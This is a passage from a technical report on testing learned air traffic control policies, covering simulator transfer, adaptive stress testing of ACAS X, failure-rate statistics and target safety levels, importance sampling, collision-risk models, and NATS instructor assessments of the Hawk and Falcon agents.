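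A policy may learn to exploit a quirk of its training simulator, such as aircraft that turn instantly. Running the unchanged policy in a simulator built by someone else is an easy way to check for this. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a system for training drones, includes such a test before real flight to identify biases specific to the first simulator.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), a Boeing-led team of Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary used a simple two-dimensional simulator to train a policy for avoiding other aircraft. They then moved it to the robotics simulator Gazebo, a detailed Boeing simulator and a real Cessna Caravan. Sending the policy's commands directly to the aircraft's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations, because the aircraft did not respond like the one in training.

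The team solved this without retraining the policy. Their program uses the policy and the simple simulator to simulate the next 400 seconds of flight, then converts the resulting path into 20 waypoints. The aircraft's own controller follows the waypoints and corrects small errors. The team had also limited turns in training to 3 degrees per second, although the Caravan can manage 5, so the real aircraft could fly any turn the policy had learned. Pang and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, lets aircraft turn faster than airliners can.

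The policy avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues don't give success rates for each simulator, so readers can't tell how much performance fell from one simulator to the next. The task was also much easier than avoiding storms in traffic, because there was only one other aircraft and it never changed course.

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a drone policy on 100 routes in a second simulator. The policy's score for following the commanded speed differed by only 13.2% between the simulators, which suggests that they agreed well. But the average deepest intrusion into the space around obstacles rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The researchers suggest training with larger margins around obstacles. A real drone then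 flew a tenth of the test cases without any intrusions, but that is too few flights to show that the second simulator overstated the risk of intrusion.

For a storm policy, the second simulator could be BlueSky or the open version of the London digital twin, with the same storms and traffic added to each. Suppose a team runs the same 1,000 encounters in both simulators. The policy fails in 20 encounters in the original simulator and 50 in the second, but only 5 of these are the same encounters. The team should investigate the 45 new failures and also the 15 that disappeared, which may come from faults in the original simulator. It should first check units and update intervals, because a mistake in connecting the policy can look like a failure to transfer. Agreement between the simulators is weaker evidence if both use the same aircraft data and storm model, since they will share any errors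 in them.

### How adaptive stress testing works

In both of these methods, the team chooses the test scenarios. Adaptive stress testing trains a second program to find them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely sequence of disturbances, such as an unexpected storm movement or a late turn, that makes the system fail.

Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state of the simulation. The search tries to maximise

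p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T),

subject to the run ending in a failure. Here p is the probability, or probability density, of each disturbance in that state. The reward for the second program has three parts:

- **At each step:** log p(xₜ | sₜ). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences score higher.
- **If the run ends in failure:** a fixed bonus.
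- **If it ends safely:** −d, where d measures how narrowly the system avoided failure.

In an invented example, an airliner is due to pass a storm cell in ten minutes, 3.5 miles outside the safety margin. In each five-minute half, the cell moves as forecast (78% probability), 2 miles closer to the route than forecast (20%) or 4 miles closer (2%). If the policy orders a turn, the pilot starts it promptly (85%) or half a minute late (15%).

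A 4-mile error in the first five minutes is harmless, because the policy responds while there is still time to turn the aircraft. After a 2-mile error, 1.5 miles remain and the policy does not order a turn. If the cell then moves another 2 miles closer, the policy orders a turn that works only if the pilot responds promptly. If it moves another 4 miles closer, even a prompt turn is too late. The table uses a failure bonus of 10 and natural logarithms.

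| First five minutes | Last five minutes | Pilot | Result | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | As forecast | Prompt | Safe by 3.5 miles | 52% | −4.2 |
| As forecast | 2 miles closer | Prompt | Safe by 1.5 miles | 13% | −3.5 |
| 2 miles closer | 2 miles closer | Late | Storm incursion | 0.60% | 4.9 |
| 2 miles closer | 4 miles closer | Prompt | Storm incursion | 0.34% | 4.3 |
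| As forecast | 4 miles closer | Late | Storm incursion | 0.23% | 3.9 |

The second row scores higher than the first, so the miss distance guides the search towards failures before it has found one. Among the failures it finds, the most likely one scores highest. That failure combines two moderate forecast errors with a slow pilot, so an engineer who tested only a single large error might miss it. Without the bonus, it would score −5.1 and the search would return the near miss instead.

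The most likely sequence accounts for only about half of the failures. The total probability of failure is 1.2%, including one sequence that the table omits. Finding the worst likely case and estimating the failure rate are therefore separate tasks.

A person can list every sequence in this small example, but not in a simulator with dozens of aircraft and hundreds of steps. Lee and colleagues use a tree search that spends most of its runs extending promising sequences and some exploring less-tried ones. The search chooses the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and receives only the likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred, so it doesn't need access to the inner workings of the policy or the simulator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure, so engineers can study it.

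For storms, the probabilities are hard to estimate. Hentzen and colleagues call the lack of probabilistic forecast data one of the main bottlenecks for tools that plan flights around uncertain storms, and a stress test needs the same data. The test also needs to account for forecast errors that persist. If a 2-mile error made a second one 60% likely instead of 20%, the top failure in the table would have a probability of 1.8%. The simulator can represent this persistence by including the current forecast error in its state.

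### What stress testing has found

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, onboard software that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random sampling, given equal computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none.

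These percentages are not failure rates, because the search started from positions already likely to lead to a near mid-air collision and then chose harmful disturbances. The individual cases are more useful. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second response delay, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In several three-aircraft encounters, conflicting coordination messages led all three to fly at the same vertical rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

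The researchers also ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. Out of 27,000 paths in each direction, they found 28 where only ACAS X failed and 39 where only TCAS did. The 28 came from only 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so many were variations on the same encounter. Whenever a team retrains a storm policy, it could use this method to look for encounters that the old version handled safely and the new one doesn't.

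Guo and colleagues ran a related search against their learned policy by letting an adversary control the speed of some aircraft. With one adversarial aircraft among the 30, an average of 2.02 aircraft per run failed to stay apart, compared with 1.20 when that aircraft changed speed at random. With five such aircraft, the figures were 5.30 and 5.20, so the adversary had almost no advantage over random behaviour. The adversary's reward depends only on how close aircraft get, not on how likely its behaviour is. The results therefore show what an aircraft trying to cause trouble could do, but they provide little evidence about ordinary pilots.

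Other studies suggest that the approach works on more than one kind of aviation software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the approach found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods did. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (Lipkis, Lee and colleagues) reports that a neural-network search performed significantly better than the earlier tree search on a system for small drones. None of these studies tested storm avoidance.

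### Asking a language model for hard scenarios

Someone still has to design the starting traffic, and experienced controllers have little time for it. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) had language models write traffic scenarios for the London digital twin. They gave the model a written request and a simplified map of each sector, a network of points 20 nautical miles apart, and asked for each aircraft's route, speed and entry time. Later versions added flight levels.

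The researchers could check the results automatically by counting the pairs of aircraft that came within 20 miles of each other. When they asked for 30 aircraft with no such pairs, GPT-5 succeeded in all ten test sectors, whereas random scenarios averaged 28.4 pairs. Producing an exact number of interactions was harder, and most models did little better than chance. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

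Gould and colleagues asked a model to make an existing conflict harder to solve, and it added a fifth aircraft at flight level 280, which a controller might have used to separate the others. This could help to test a policy, because a random generator would rarely block the obvious solution so precisely.

But the model gets no feedback on how the policy responds, so a scenario that looks difficult may be easy for the policy. A team could run each scenario, give the model the result and prompt it for a harder version, then use adaptive stress testing to vary the details. The team would also have to add storms, because Gould and colleagues leave unexpected events to future work. They also plan trials in which controllers judge how well the scenarios meet subtler requests.

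A more systematic alternative is to generate scenarios from a formal description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operating domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2024) automate this for aviation in *Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems*. This makes it easier to check that the tests cover all the stated conditions, but a language model may be better at inventing awkward details.

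### Whether harder training helps

Once a search has found weaknesses, a team can train the policy on more varied or harder conditions. One common method is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's settings from one training run to the next so the policy can't rely on any single value.

The most direct evidence on traffic density comes from *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* (2024), in which Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra at Delft University of Technology trained policies for drones that climb and descend through layers of other drones above a city. They trained at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square nautical mile and tested at densities from 25 to 300. In nearly every case, the policy trained at 2,000 lost separation less often than policies trained at the test density.

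The researchers' explanation is that close encounters are rare in light traffic, so a policy gets little practice at resolving them. The policy trained at 25 seems to have learned to slow its climb or descent and wait for space, which stopped working when the layers filled up. Training in extremely dense traffic gave a policy more practice and a wider variety of encounters.

The advantage faded in light traffic. At densities of 25 and 50, the policy trained at 2,000 did no better than a simple rule that makes the smallest change needed to avoid a conflict, and its losses of separation were more severe than at higher densities. The other drones also flew straight without reacting, and the reward penalised only losses of separation. A storm policy that is penalised for every extra mile might respond to training in extreme conditions by making long, unnecessary detours.

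Badea and colleagues don't report running their 20-aircraft policy with 10 aircraft, which could have checked the finding for airliners. They did add wind and position errors of up to 500 metres. Losses of separation averaged 0.52 per run without wind or errors, 0.48 with the errors present half the time, and 0.79 with the errors always present. But they trained a new policy for each setting and tested it in that setting, so the figures don't show whether a policy trained with errors performs better in conditions that weren't in its training.

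Recent tests of domain randomisation on real aircraft have used small drones. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) compares racing policies trained with different amounts of variation in the drone's properties. On real drones, performance was best with 10% variation and worse with 20% or 30%, and with none the drone missed the gates. The difference between simulated and real scores grew as the variation shrank, so the policy that flew best in reality was not the one whose simulated score was closest to its real score.

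*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) likewise found that too much randomisation made a drone controller significantly worse, and recommends varying properties such as mass and thrust by 10 to 20%. But its drone remained stable without randomisation, perhaps because its task was less demanding than racing. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained racing drones with delays of up to 40 milliseconds, whereas an airliner may start its turn 30 seconds after the policy chooses it. A storm policy therefore needs randomisation ranges based on recorded flights and storms.

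To find out whether wider training helps, a team can train one policy on a narrow range of conditions and another on a wide range, then test both on ordinary conditions and on conditions outside both ranges. If the wide-range policy does better only in extreme conditions and adds miles on ordinary days, the team must decide whether the improvement justifies the extra miles. If the team trains a policy on failures from an earlier search, it should run a new search from different starting situations, because the policy may have learned to handle only those encounters.

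### Failures the simulator cannot produce

None of the methods described here can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. If simulated pilots always obey, ten million runs will not show what happens when a pilot refuses to turn towards a storm. Training under harder conditions doesn't remove this limit, because lengthening a delay from 10 to 30 seconds still doesn't produce a refusal.

In the ACAS X tests, the simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always followed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search therefore couldn't find failures that required a bad measurement or a slower pilot. The simulator also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were more likely than in real flying. Lee and colleagues also warn that failures may exist even when a search finds none.

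A team can look for events the simulator leaves out by collecting incident reports and asking controllers what has gone wrong on stormy days. It should then try to reproduce each event by hand in the simulator, such as a pilot returning to the route without asking, radar losing an aircraft behind a dense cell, or the next sector's controller refusing a diverted flight. If the simulator can't represent an event, the team should add it and repeat the search, or list it as untested.

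## How much simulated flying would show that failures are rare enough

A search shows how a policy can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use. To estimate the failure rate, testers run many random encounters and count the failures. Even if they find none, the true rate may be well above zero.

### What a hundred clean runs can show

Pang and colleagues ran their busiest Singapore test, with eight aircraft and two storm cells, 100 times and report a loss of separation rate of zero. If the true probability that a run contains at least one loss is p, the probability of 100 runs without a loss is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% when p is 1%, so a policy that loses separation in one run out of a hundred would often complete the test without a loss. When p is 3%, it is just under 5%.

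The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. For n clean runs:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to the rule of three, if a policy completes n simulated runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 100 runs, the limit is 3% per run. A policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in 100 runs at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the policy's failure rate is below 3%.

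A run lasts at most half an hour, so eight aircraft fly at most 4 hours per run and 400 hours in total. Dividing 3 by 400 gives an upper limit of about 0.0075 losses per flight hour, or one every 133 hours. The aircraft probably flew fewer hours, because they enter at different times and leave at their exits. If they flew 250 hours, the limit would be 0.012.

The sample size is 100 runs rather than 800 aircraft, because aircraft in the same run are not independent trials. They meet the same storms and react to one another, and every loss of separation involves two of them. Counting each aircraft as a trial would lower the limit to under 0.4% per aircraft, but the true rate could be much higher. If 3% of runs contain a storm that drives all eight aircraft together, and the rest are harmless, then 3% of aircraft lose separation. That is eight times the per-aircraft limit, yet 100 runs would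 show no losses of separation about one time in 20.

The runs are independent because the simulator draws new traffic for each one. The limit per flight hour is 3% divided by 4 hours, or 0.0075, assuming one loss of separation in each bad run. If bad runs typically contained two, the limit would double to 0.015. A team that replays recorded storms has to count days instead of runs, because runs from the same day have the same weather.

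The same issue affects failures that did happen, such as the roughly 40 storm incursions in this test, a rate of 5%. If the incursions were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 3.5 to 6.5%. If ten bad runs had four incursions each, it would be about 2 to 8%. Readers can't tell which range applies if a study reports only rates per aircraft.

The zero rate for eight aircraft was probably also lucky. With seven aircraft, which should be easier, 1% of aircraft lost separation. That is about seven aircraft, or three or four pairs, so perhaps 3 or 4% of runs went wrong, slightly above the upper limit for eight aircraft. The published rates are whole percentages, so a single pair losing separation among 800 aircraft could appear as zero. With one bad run, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

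A team that retrains its policy after a failure has to restart its count of failure-free runs. Even then, a policy that fails in 3% of runs will complete 100 runs in a row without a failure about once in 21 attempts. A team that kept retraining until it got 100 such runs could report that result even if retraining hadn't improved the policy.

### The target level of safety

The usual target level of safety for en route collisions is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or five per billion hours. It applies separately to each direction in which aircraft can lose their spacing. The Southeast Asia Safety Monitoring Agency (SEASMA, 2026) applies it to lateral risk, between aircraft on neighbouring routes, and to longitudinal risk, between aircraft following one another. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) uses the same figure for vertical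 risk and allows at most half of it for technical causes such as altimeter errors.

SEASMA monitors four routes over the South China Sea, including N884 and M767, two of the three routes in the Singapore test. Its estimates for 2025 range from 0.16 to 0.79 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, well within the target. The region's planning group adopted the target for changes in separation minima, so applying it to a learned policy extends its purpose. The target also covers only collisions, so a team would need a separate limit for flying into storms.

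European states use a different target, which *Quantitative Safety Levels* gives as 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. It is higher partly because it covers every kind of accident that air traffic management directly contributes to, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

Showing a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour takes 3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million flight hours without a collision, by the rule of three. Aircraft spend about 54,752 hours a year on the four South China Sea routes, so accumulating that many hours there would take nearly 11,000 years. The *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026), from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, gives annual flying as 11.1 million hours in its Asia area and 3.8 million in its Pacific area. Even with both areas combined, it would take 40 years. Monitoring agencies therefore estimate collision risk from smaller, more frequent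 errors.

### Whether computers can supply the hours

A simulator can produce flight hours much faster. Pepper and colleagues run a single sector of their London digital twin at about 50 times real time. With eight aircraft in the sector:

1. 600 million flight hours ÷ 8 aircraft = 75 million hours of simulated airspace.
2. 75 million ÷ 50 = 1.5 million machine-hours.
3. 1.5 million ÷ 1,000 machines = 1,500 hours, or about two months.

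At this speed, one machine could repeat the 400-hour Singapore test in an hour. Adding storms would slow the twin, but a large organisation could still afford the computing.

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) sorts harmful outcomes into classes by how often they are expected to occur. For each class, the table shows how much flying without the outcome occurring would place it in that class or a rarer one, assuming the same eight aircraft and speed.

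| FAA class | Expected rate per flight hour | Event-free flight hours | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more | None | None |
| Probable | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| Remote | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 750 |
| Extremely remote | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 75,000 |
| Extremely improbable | Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 7.5 million |

The Singapore test gives an upper limit of 0.0075 losses of separation per flight hour, which falls in the "frequent" class. The true rate may be much lower, but 100 runs are too few to show it.

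Simulating 600 million hours without a collision would show only that collisions are rare in the simulator. The FAA manual similarly warns that a procedure with no incidents on record can still lead to one, because the conditions that expose the danger may not have arisen yet.

A simulator with perfectly realistic altimeters but no operational errors would miss most of the estimated vertical risk in Pacific airspace, however long it ran. ICAO puts that risk in 2025 at 5.67 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, which is above the target. Operational errors account for 5.45 of this, or 96%, and technical causes for the other 0.22. Coordination mistakes between control units caused 70 of the 147 recorded height deviations.

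### How far the real failure rate could differ

Mathematics offers a general limit on this error. The total variation distance between the simulator and real airspace is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

TV = max over all events A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|

A failure is one such event, so P_real(failure) ≤ P_sim(failure) + TV.

In the earlier example, closing gaps made up 1% of simulated encounters and 10% of real ones. If the encounters were otherwise alike, the total variation distance would be 0.09. The policy's failure rate rose from 0.6% to 5.1%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points, within the limit of 9.

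The bound is far too loose for rare events. Descent times in Pepper and colleagues' twin differed from real ones by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.158. Total variation distance covers every possible event, so it must be at least as large, and including more variables can't reduce it. Taking the measured figure at face value, the bound couldn't guarantee a real failure probability below 15.8%, even after an unlimited number of simulated descents without a failure, and 15.8% is more than 30 million times the target for a flight of about an hour.

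More data would not make the bound useful. Even if the twin were perfect, comparing it with its archive of 20 million flights could give a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.0003 by chance alone, which is 60,000 times the target.

The simulator can still be useful. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the whole difference between simulation and real airspace falls on flights that fail. The real effect may be smaller. For example, errors in descent time may hardly affect aircraft cruising around a storm. A team can make a narrower argument on such grounds, but it must defend the assumption behind each one.

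The team could limit the ratio of the probabilities instead of the difference. If no kind of run is more than c times as likely in real airspace as in the simulator, then P_real(failure) ≤ c × P_sim(failure). With c at 10, the team would need a simulated rate below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would take 6 billion hours without a failure to show. But the ratios for independent conditions multiply, so if the simulator makes each of ten such conditions half as likely as it really is, c is 1,024. And because real pilots sometimes refuse an instruction, c is infinite if the simulator never produces one who does.

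The team can also use radar archives to measure how often gaps close, and use the simulator only to estimate what recordings can't show, which is how often the policy fails when they do. In the example, this gives 10% × 50% + 90% × 0.1% = 5.1%, the correct real rate, even though the simulator produces too few closing gaps. The team still has to show that simulated closing gaps are as difficult as real ones.

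A team can also make the simulator harsher than reality, with pilots who respond more slowly, larger forecast errors and denser traffic. The simulated failure rate is then an upper limit on the real one, provided that each change makes failure more likely. The team needs to check this, because a late turn occasionally keeps two aircraft apart when a prompt turn would have brought them too close.

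### Making rare conditions common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the difference. Adaptive stress testing can suggest which conditions to simulate more often.

Suppose a storm forecast goes badly wrong in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the policy then fails 20% of the time. Such a failure would occur in 1 encounter in 50,000 on average. In 10,000 ordinary runs, a team would expect one bad forecast and would probably see no failures.

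The team instead makes the forecast go wrong in about half of 1,000 runs. It gives each run a weight equal to its probability in the original simulator divided by the probability used in the test:

- **Bad forecast:** 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002
- **Any other forecast:** 0.9999 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2

About 500 runs have a bad forecast, and the policy fails in about 100 of them. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002, which is correct. Its 95% margin of error is about ±19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.5 million runs to match that precision.

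But this estimates only failures caused by bad forecasts. If the other 500 runs contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate in ordinary conditions, which is 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling therefore can't replace a large number of runs unless the team has good reason to believe that nearly all failures come from the conditions it chose.

The weights also depend on the original probabilities. If bad forecasts happen once in 1,000 encounters rather than the assumed once in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Changing many conditions at once is also risky because the weights multiply. Making a disturbance 10% more likely at each of 150 steps can change a run's weight by a factor of 1.6 million, so a few runs may determine the whole estimate.

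### From a loss of separation to a collision

Collisions are so rare that air traffic control providers monitor substitutes such as losses of separation, according to *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from their trade body, CANSO. To compare a count of these losses with the target, a team has to estimate how many would become collisions.

Agencies that monitor air routes use the Reich model, which treats each aircraft as a box. As the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency explains, two aircraft collide only if their boxes overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. For neighbouring routes with traffic in opposite directions, SEASMA calculates the risk per flight hour as:

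N = P_y × P_z × (λₓ ÷ Sₓ) × E × [V ÷ λₓ + v_y ÷ 2λ_y + v_z ÷ 2λ_z]

P_y and P_z are the probabilities of sideways and vertical overlap. The λ values are the aircraft's length, wingspan and height, V is its speed, and v_y and v_z are the pair's sideways and vertical closing speeds. E, the occupancy, measures how often another aircraft is within the distance Sₓ, here 120 nautical miles. With the published values, the factors other than P_y multiply to about 0.24. The estimated risk of 0.156 × 10⁻⁹ for routes 50 miles apart therefore implies a P_y of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

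A storm policy doesn't fit this formula well, because it steers aircraft off their routes and may send several towards the same gap. A simpler calculation gives a rough estimate of how often a loss of separation would end in a collision if the two aircraft were at the same assigned level and nobody intervened further. If their timing is random, every passing distance from 0 to 5 miles is equally likely. They overlap horizontally if they pass within about one aircraft length, or 0.04 miles, which has a probability of 0.8%. SEASMA uses a probability of 0.538 for vertical overlap at the same assigned level. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a collision in about 0.43% of losses of separation, or one in 230.

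The upper limit from the Singapore test then becomes 0.0075 × 0.43%, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour, which is more than 6,000 times the target for one dimension. But counting losses of separation takes far less simulation than counting collisions. The last row of the table uses an invented figure for onboard collision avoidance, which is assumed to prevent nine out of ten of the remaining collisions.

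| What the team counts | Rate it must show per flight hour | Event-free flight hours | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million | 1.5 million |
| Losses of separation | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 million | 6,400 |
| Losses of separation, with credit for onboard equipment | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 260,000 | 640 |

The savings depend on the assumed 0.43% and nine out of ten being accurate. A policy whose losses of separation mostly bring aircraft to 4.9 miles apart would cause fewer collisions than assumed, and one that sends aircraft close together through a narrow gap could cause more. The simulator should therefore follow both aircraft to their closest point and record the distance. Pang and colleagues' simulator probably removes an aircraft after its first failure, which would make this impossible.

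The recorded distances also show how serious the losses are. The FAA manual rates an encounter between aircraft in flight as minor if they are more than 500 feet apart with ample time to react, major at 100 to 500 feet, and hazardous at less than 100 feet. A loss can occur at any distance below five nautical miles, or about 30,000 feet, so a count of losses mixes very different events.

Under the same manual, a team may credit a safety layer only if it is already operating and has proved effective. The team must also show that the layer is available in the situation being assessed. Creditable layers can include onboard collision avoidance, but not a monitor that the team only plans to build.

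SEASMA's longitudinal calculation is a detailed example of how to account for a controller as a layer of protection. It allows 4 minutes for the controller to notice a problem, send a message and get a response from the aircraft, including 30 seconds to recognise the conflict, 90 seconds for the message to reach the aircraft and 30 seconds for the pilot to react. For cases where messages or position reports fail, it also includes delays of 10.5 minutes, weighted at 4.75%, and 13.5 minutes, weighted at 5%. If a learned policy replaces that controller, the team can't also count the controller as a backup.

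A team can multiply the failure probabilities of separate layers only if the layers fail independently, which is doubtful in storms. A closing gap in a storm may push three aircraft together, and the ACAS X prototypes failed in some of Lee and colleagues' three-aircraft encounters. If onboard equipment failed in half of the encounters that the policy mishandles, rather than one in ten, the hours required in the last row of the table would rise from 260,000 to 1.3 million.

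## Assessment by controllers and trials on live traffic data

In January 2025, an automated controller called Falcon handled three simulated exam exercises without a loss of separation. The assessor still graded its safety unsatisfactory, because the grade also depended on whether the aircraft would have stayed apart if Falcon had given no further instructions.

### Why a clean separation record can fail

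NATS uses the term "ensuring separation" for a stricter standard than maintaining separation. Carvell and colleagues explain that an instruction meets this standard only if it leaves the aircraft safe even when the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly.

A policy has no reason to learn this if its reward penalises only losses of separation. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* criticises earlier work on these grounds, because such a reward accepts solutions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe. Its own reward looks ahead. At each 6-second step, it subtracts

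2 × (1 − d/150) × e^(−(m/5)²)

where d is the current distance between the two aircraft in nautical miles and m is the predicted distance at their closest point.

Suppose two aircraft are 60 miles apart and on course to pass 2 miles from each other. The penalty is 1.02 points per step. If the policy turns one of them so that they will pass 10 miles apart, the penalty drops to 0.02 at once. A reward based only on losses of separation would give the policy no signal until the aircraft were within 5 miles. But the formula uses a single predicted path for each aircraft, so unlike a controller, it doesn't allow for wind errors or slow pilots.

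To test whether aircraft stay separated when a policy's instructions stop, a team can cut off the policy at a random moment in simulation, let the aircraft continue on their last instructions for 15 minutes, and count the losses of separation. Pepper and colleagues include "assured-safety indicators" among the automatic measures in their London digital twin. They say such measures don't fully capture whether a decision was appropriate, so they also have controllers assess the agents.

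Storms make it harder to keep aircraft safely apart. Two aircraft on parallel headings 8 miles apart will stay apart in clear weather, but in a storm either pilot may need to turn towards the other. Keeping them 1,000 feet apart vertically is usually safer because it still works if one of them deviates sideways, although severe turbulence can push an aircraft off its level. Pang and colleagues' storm policy can't use vertical separation because all its aircraft fly at the same level.

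### The trainee course adapted for machines

Machine Basic Training is Project Bluebird's version of the five-month Basic course that all new NATS trainees take. Human trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, giving instructions by voice to a person who plays the pilots. UK regulations determine what the course must cover, so its standards don't depend on what suits a particular algorithm, as a researcher's own measures might.

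The course tests 39 objectives through practical exercises. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped the Bluebird team decide which of them a machine should meet. They kept four of the six competencies (safety, controlling, planning and coordination) and left out communication and human factors. The assessment works as follows:

1. Developers run their agent on the practice exercises as often as they like, and instructors comment on its behaviour.
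2. The agent controls three exam exercises of 30 minutes each, which the course keeps hidden until the exam.
3. An instructor watches each run, grades each competency as not, partly, mostly or fully achieved, and writes down the reasons.
4. A certified assessor reads the three reports together and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent passes only if all four are satisfactory.

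The assessment has no fixed pass mark. The assessor examines every grade below "fully achieved" and will probably forgive a small, isolated error, but not a repeated flaw in technique.

Three exercises are far too few to estimate a failure rate. An agent with a 63% chance of losing separation in each exercise would still have a 5% chance of completing all three without losing it. The exam provides a different kind of evidence, because an instructor can judge every decision in the 90 minutes, including those that happened to cause no harm.

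### How closely instructors agree

To check how much a grade depends on the instructor, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by automated agents. At least seven instructors graded each run independently.

Spearman's rho measures how similarly two instructors rank the runs, from −1 for opposite orders through 0 for no relation to 1 for identical orders. It averaged 0.59 across pairs of instructors. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both figures were clearly higher than the agreement expected by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling each scenario's scores many times. Instructors graded machines about as consistently as they graded people.

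If k instructors rank the same runs without ties, the average rho equals (kW − 1) ÷ (k − 1), so the two statistics are not separate pieces of evidence. With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, the formula gives 0.58, almost exactly the published value.

An average correlation of 0.59 is moderate agreement. Pooling the grades would make them much more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average grade from k instructors has a reliability of about kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r], where r is the correlation between two instructors' grades. This gives 0.91 for seven instructors, but only one instructor watches each run in the exam, so the assessor's review of the written reasons is an important check.

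Ranking statistics also can't show whether instructors agree on what is good enough. If one instructor graded every run one level lower than another, both would still rank the runs in the same order. Carvell and colleagues report that intraclass correlation, which can detect such a difference, gave similar results, but they don't include the figures.

### The January and August 2025 rounds

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts and from training material. Falcon chooses each aircraft's route and levels with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of plans and keeps the better ones. Neither is a learned policy. In the table, a pass means the assessor graded the competency satisfactory.

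| Agent and round | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In January, Hawk failed on coordination because aircraft missed their exit levels, the levels agreed with the next sector, three times. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk hadn't tried circling the aircraft to lose height. Hawk's plans also seemed short-term. The developers then changed its rules to give exit levels more priority, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level.

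Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the exit conditions. It scored lower than Hawk in controlling, partly because its highly optimised paths didn't resemble the techniques instructors teach. A learned policy could have the same problem, especially if its reward penalises every extra mile. The lower score may partly reflect a preference for familiar methods, but a controller who has to take over from an agent also needs to understand quickly what it was doing.

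In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the project's research at NATS, gives another reason for one agent's failure. He says the team had limited how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and this hurt its long-term planning. Cannon doesn't name the agent, and he attributes the problem to processing power, not to the design. Processing power can't fully explain the January results, because Hawk improved after its developers changed its rules.

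Neither agent passed safety in any round. The assessor's comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation over three half-hour exercises, or about one problem every 13 minutes, although no aircraft lost separation.

Hawk's improvement may also be less general than it looks. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones both times. Its developers had also read detailed comments on its mistakes before the second attempt. A new set of exercises would show whether the changes also help in unfamiliar traffic. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, which seems generous because the one competency it failed is the most important.

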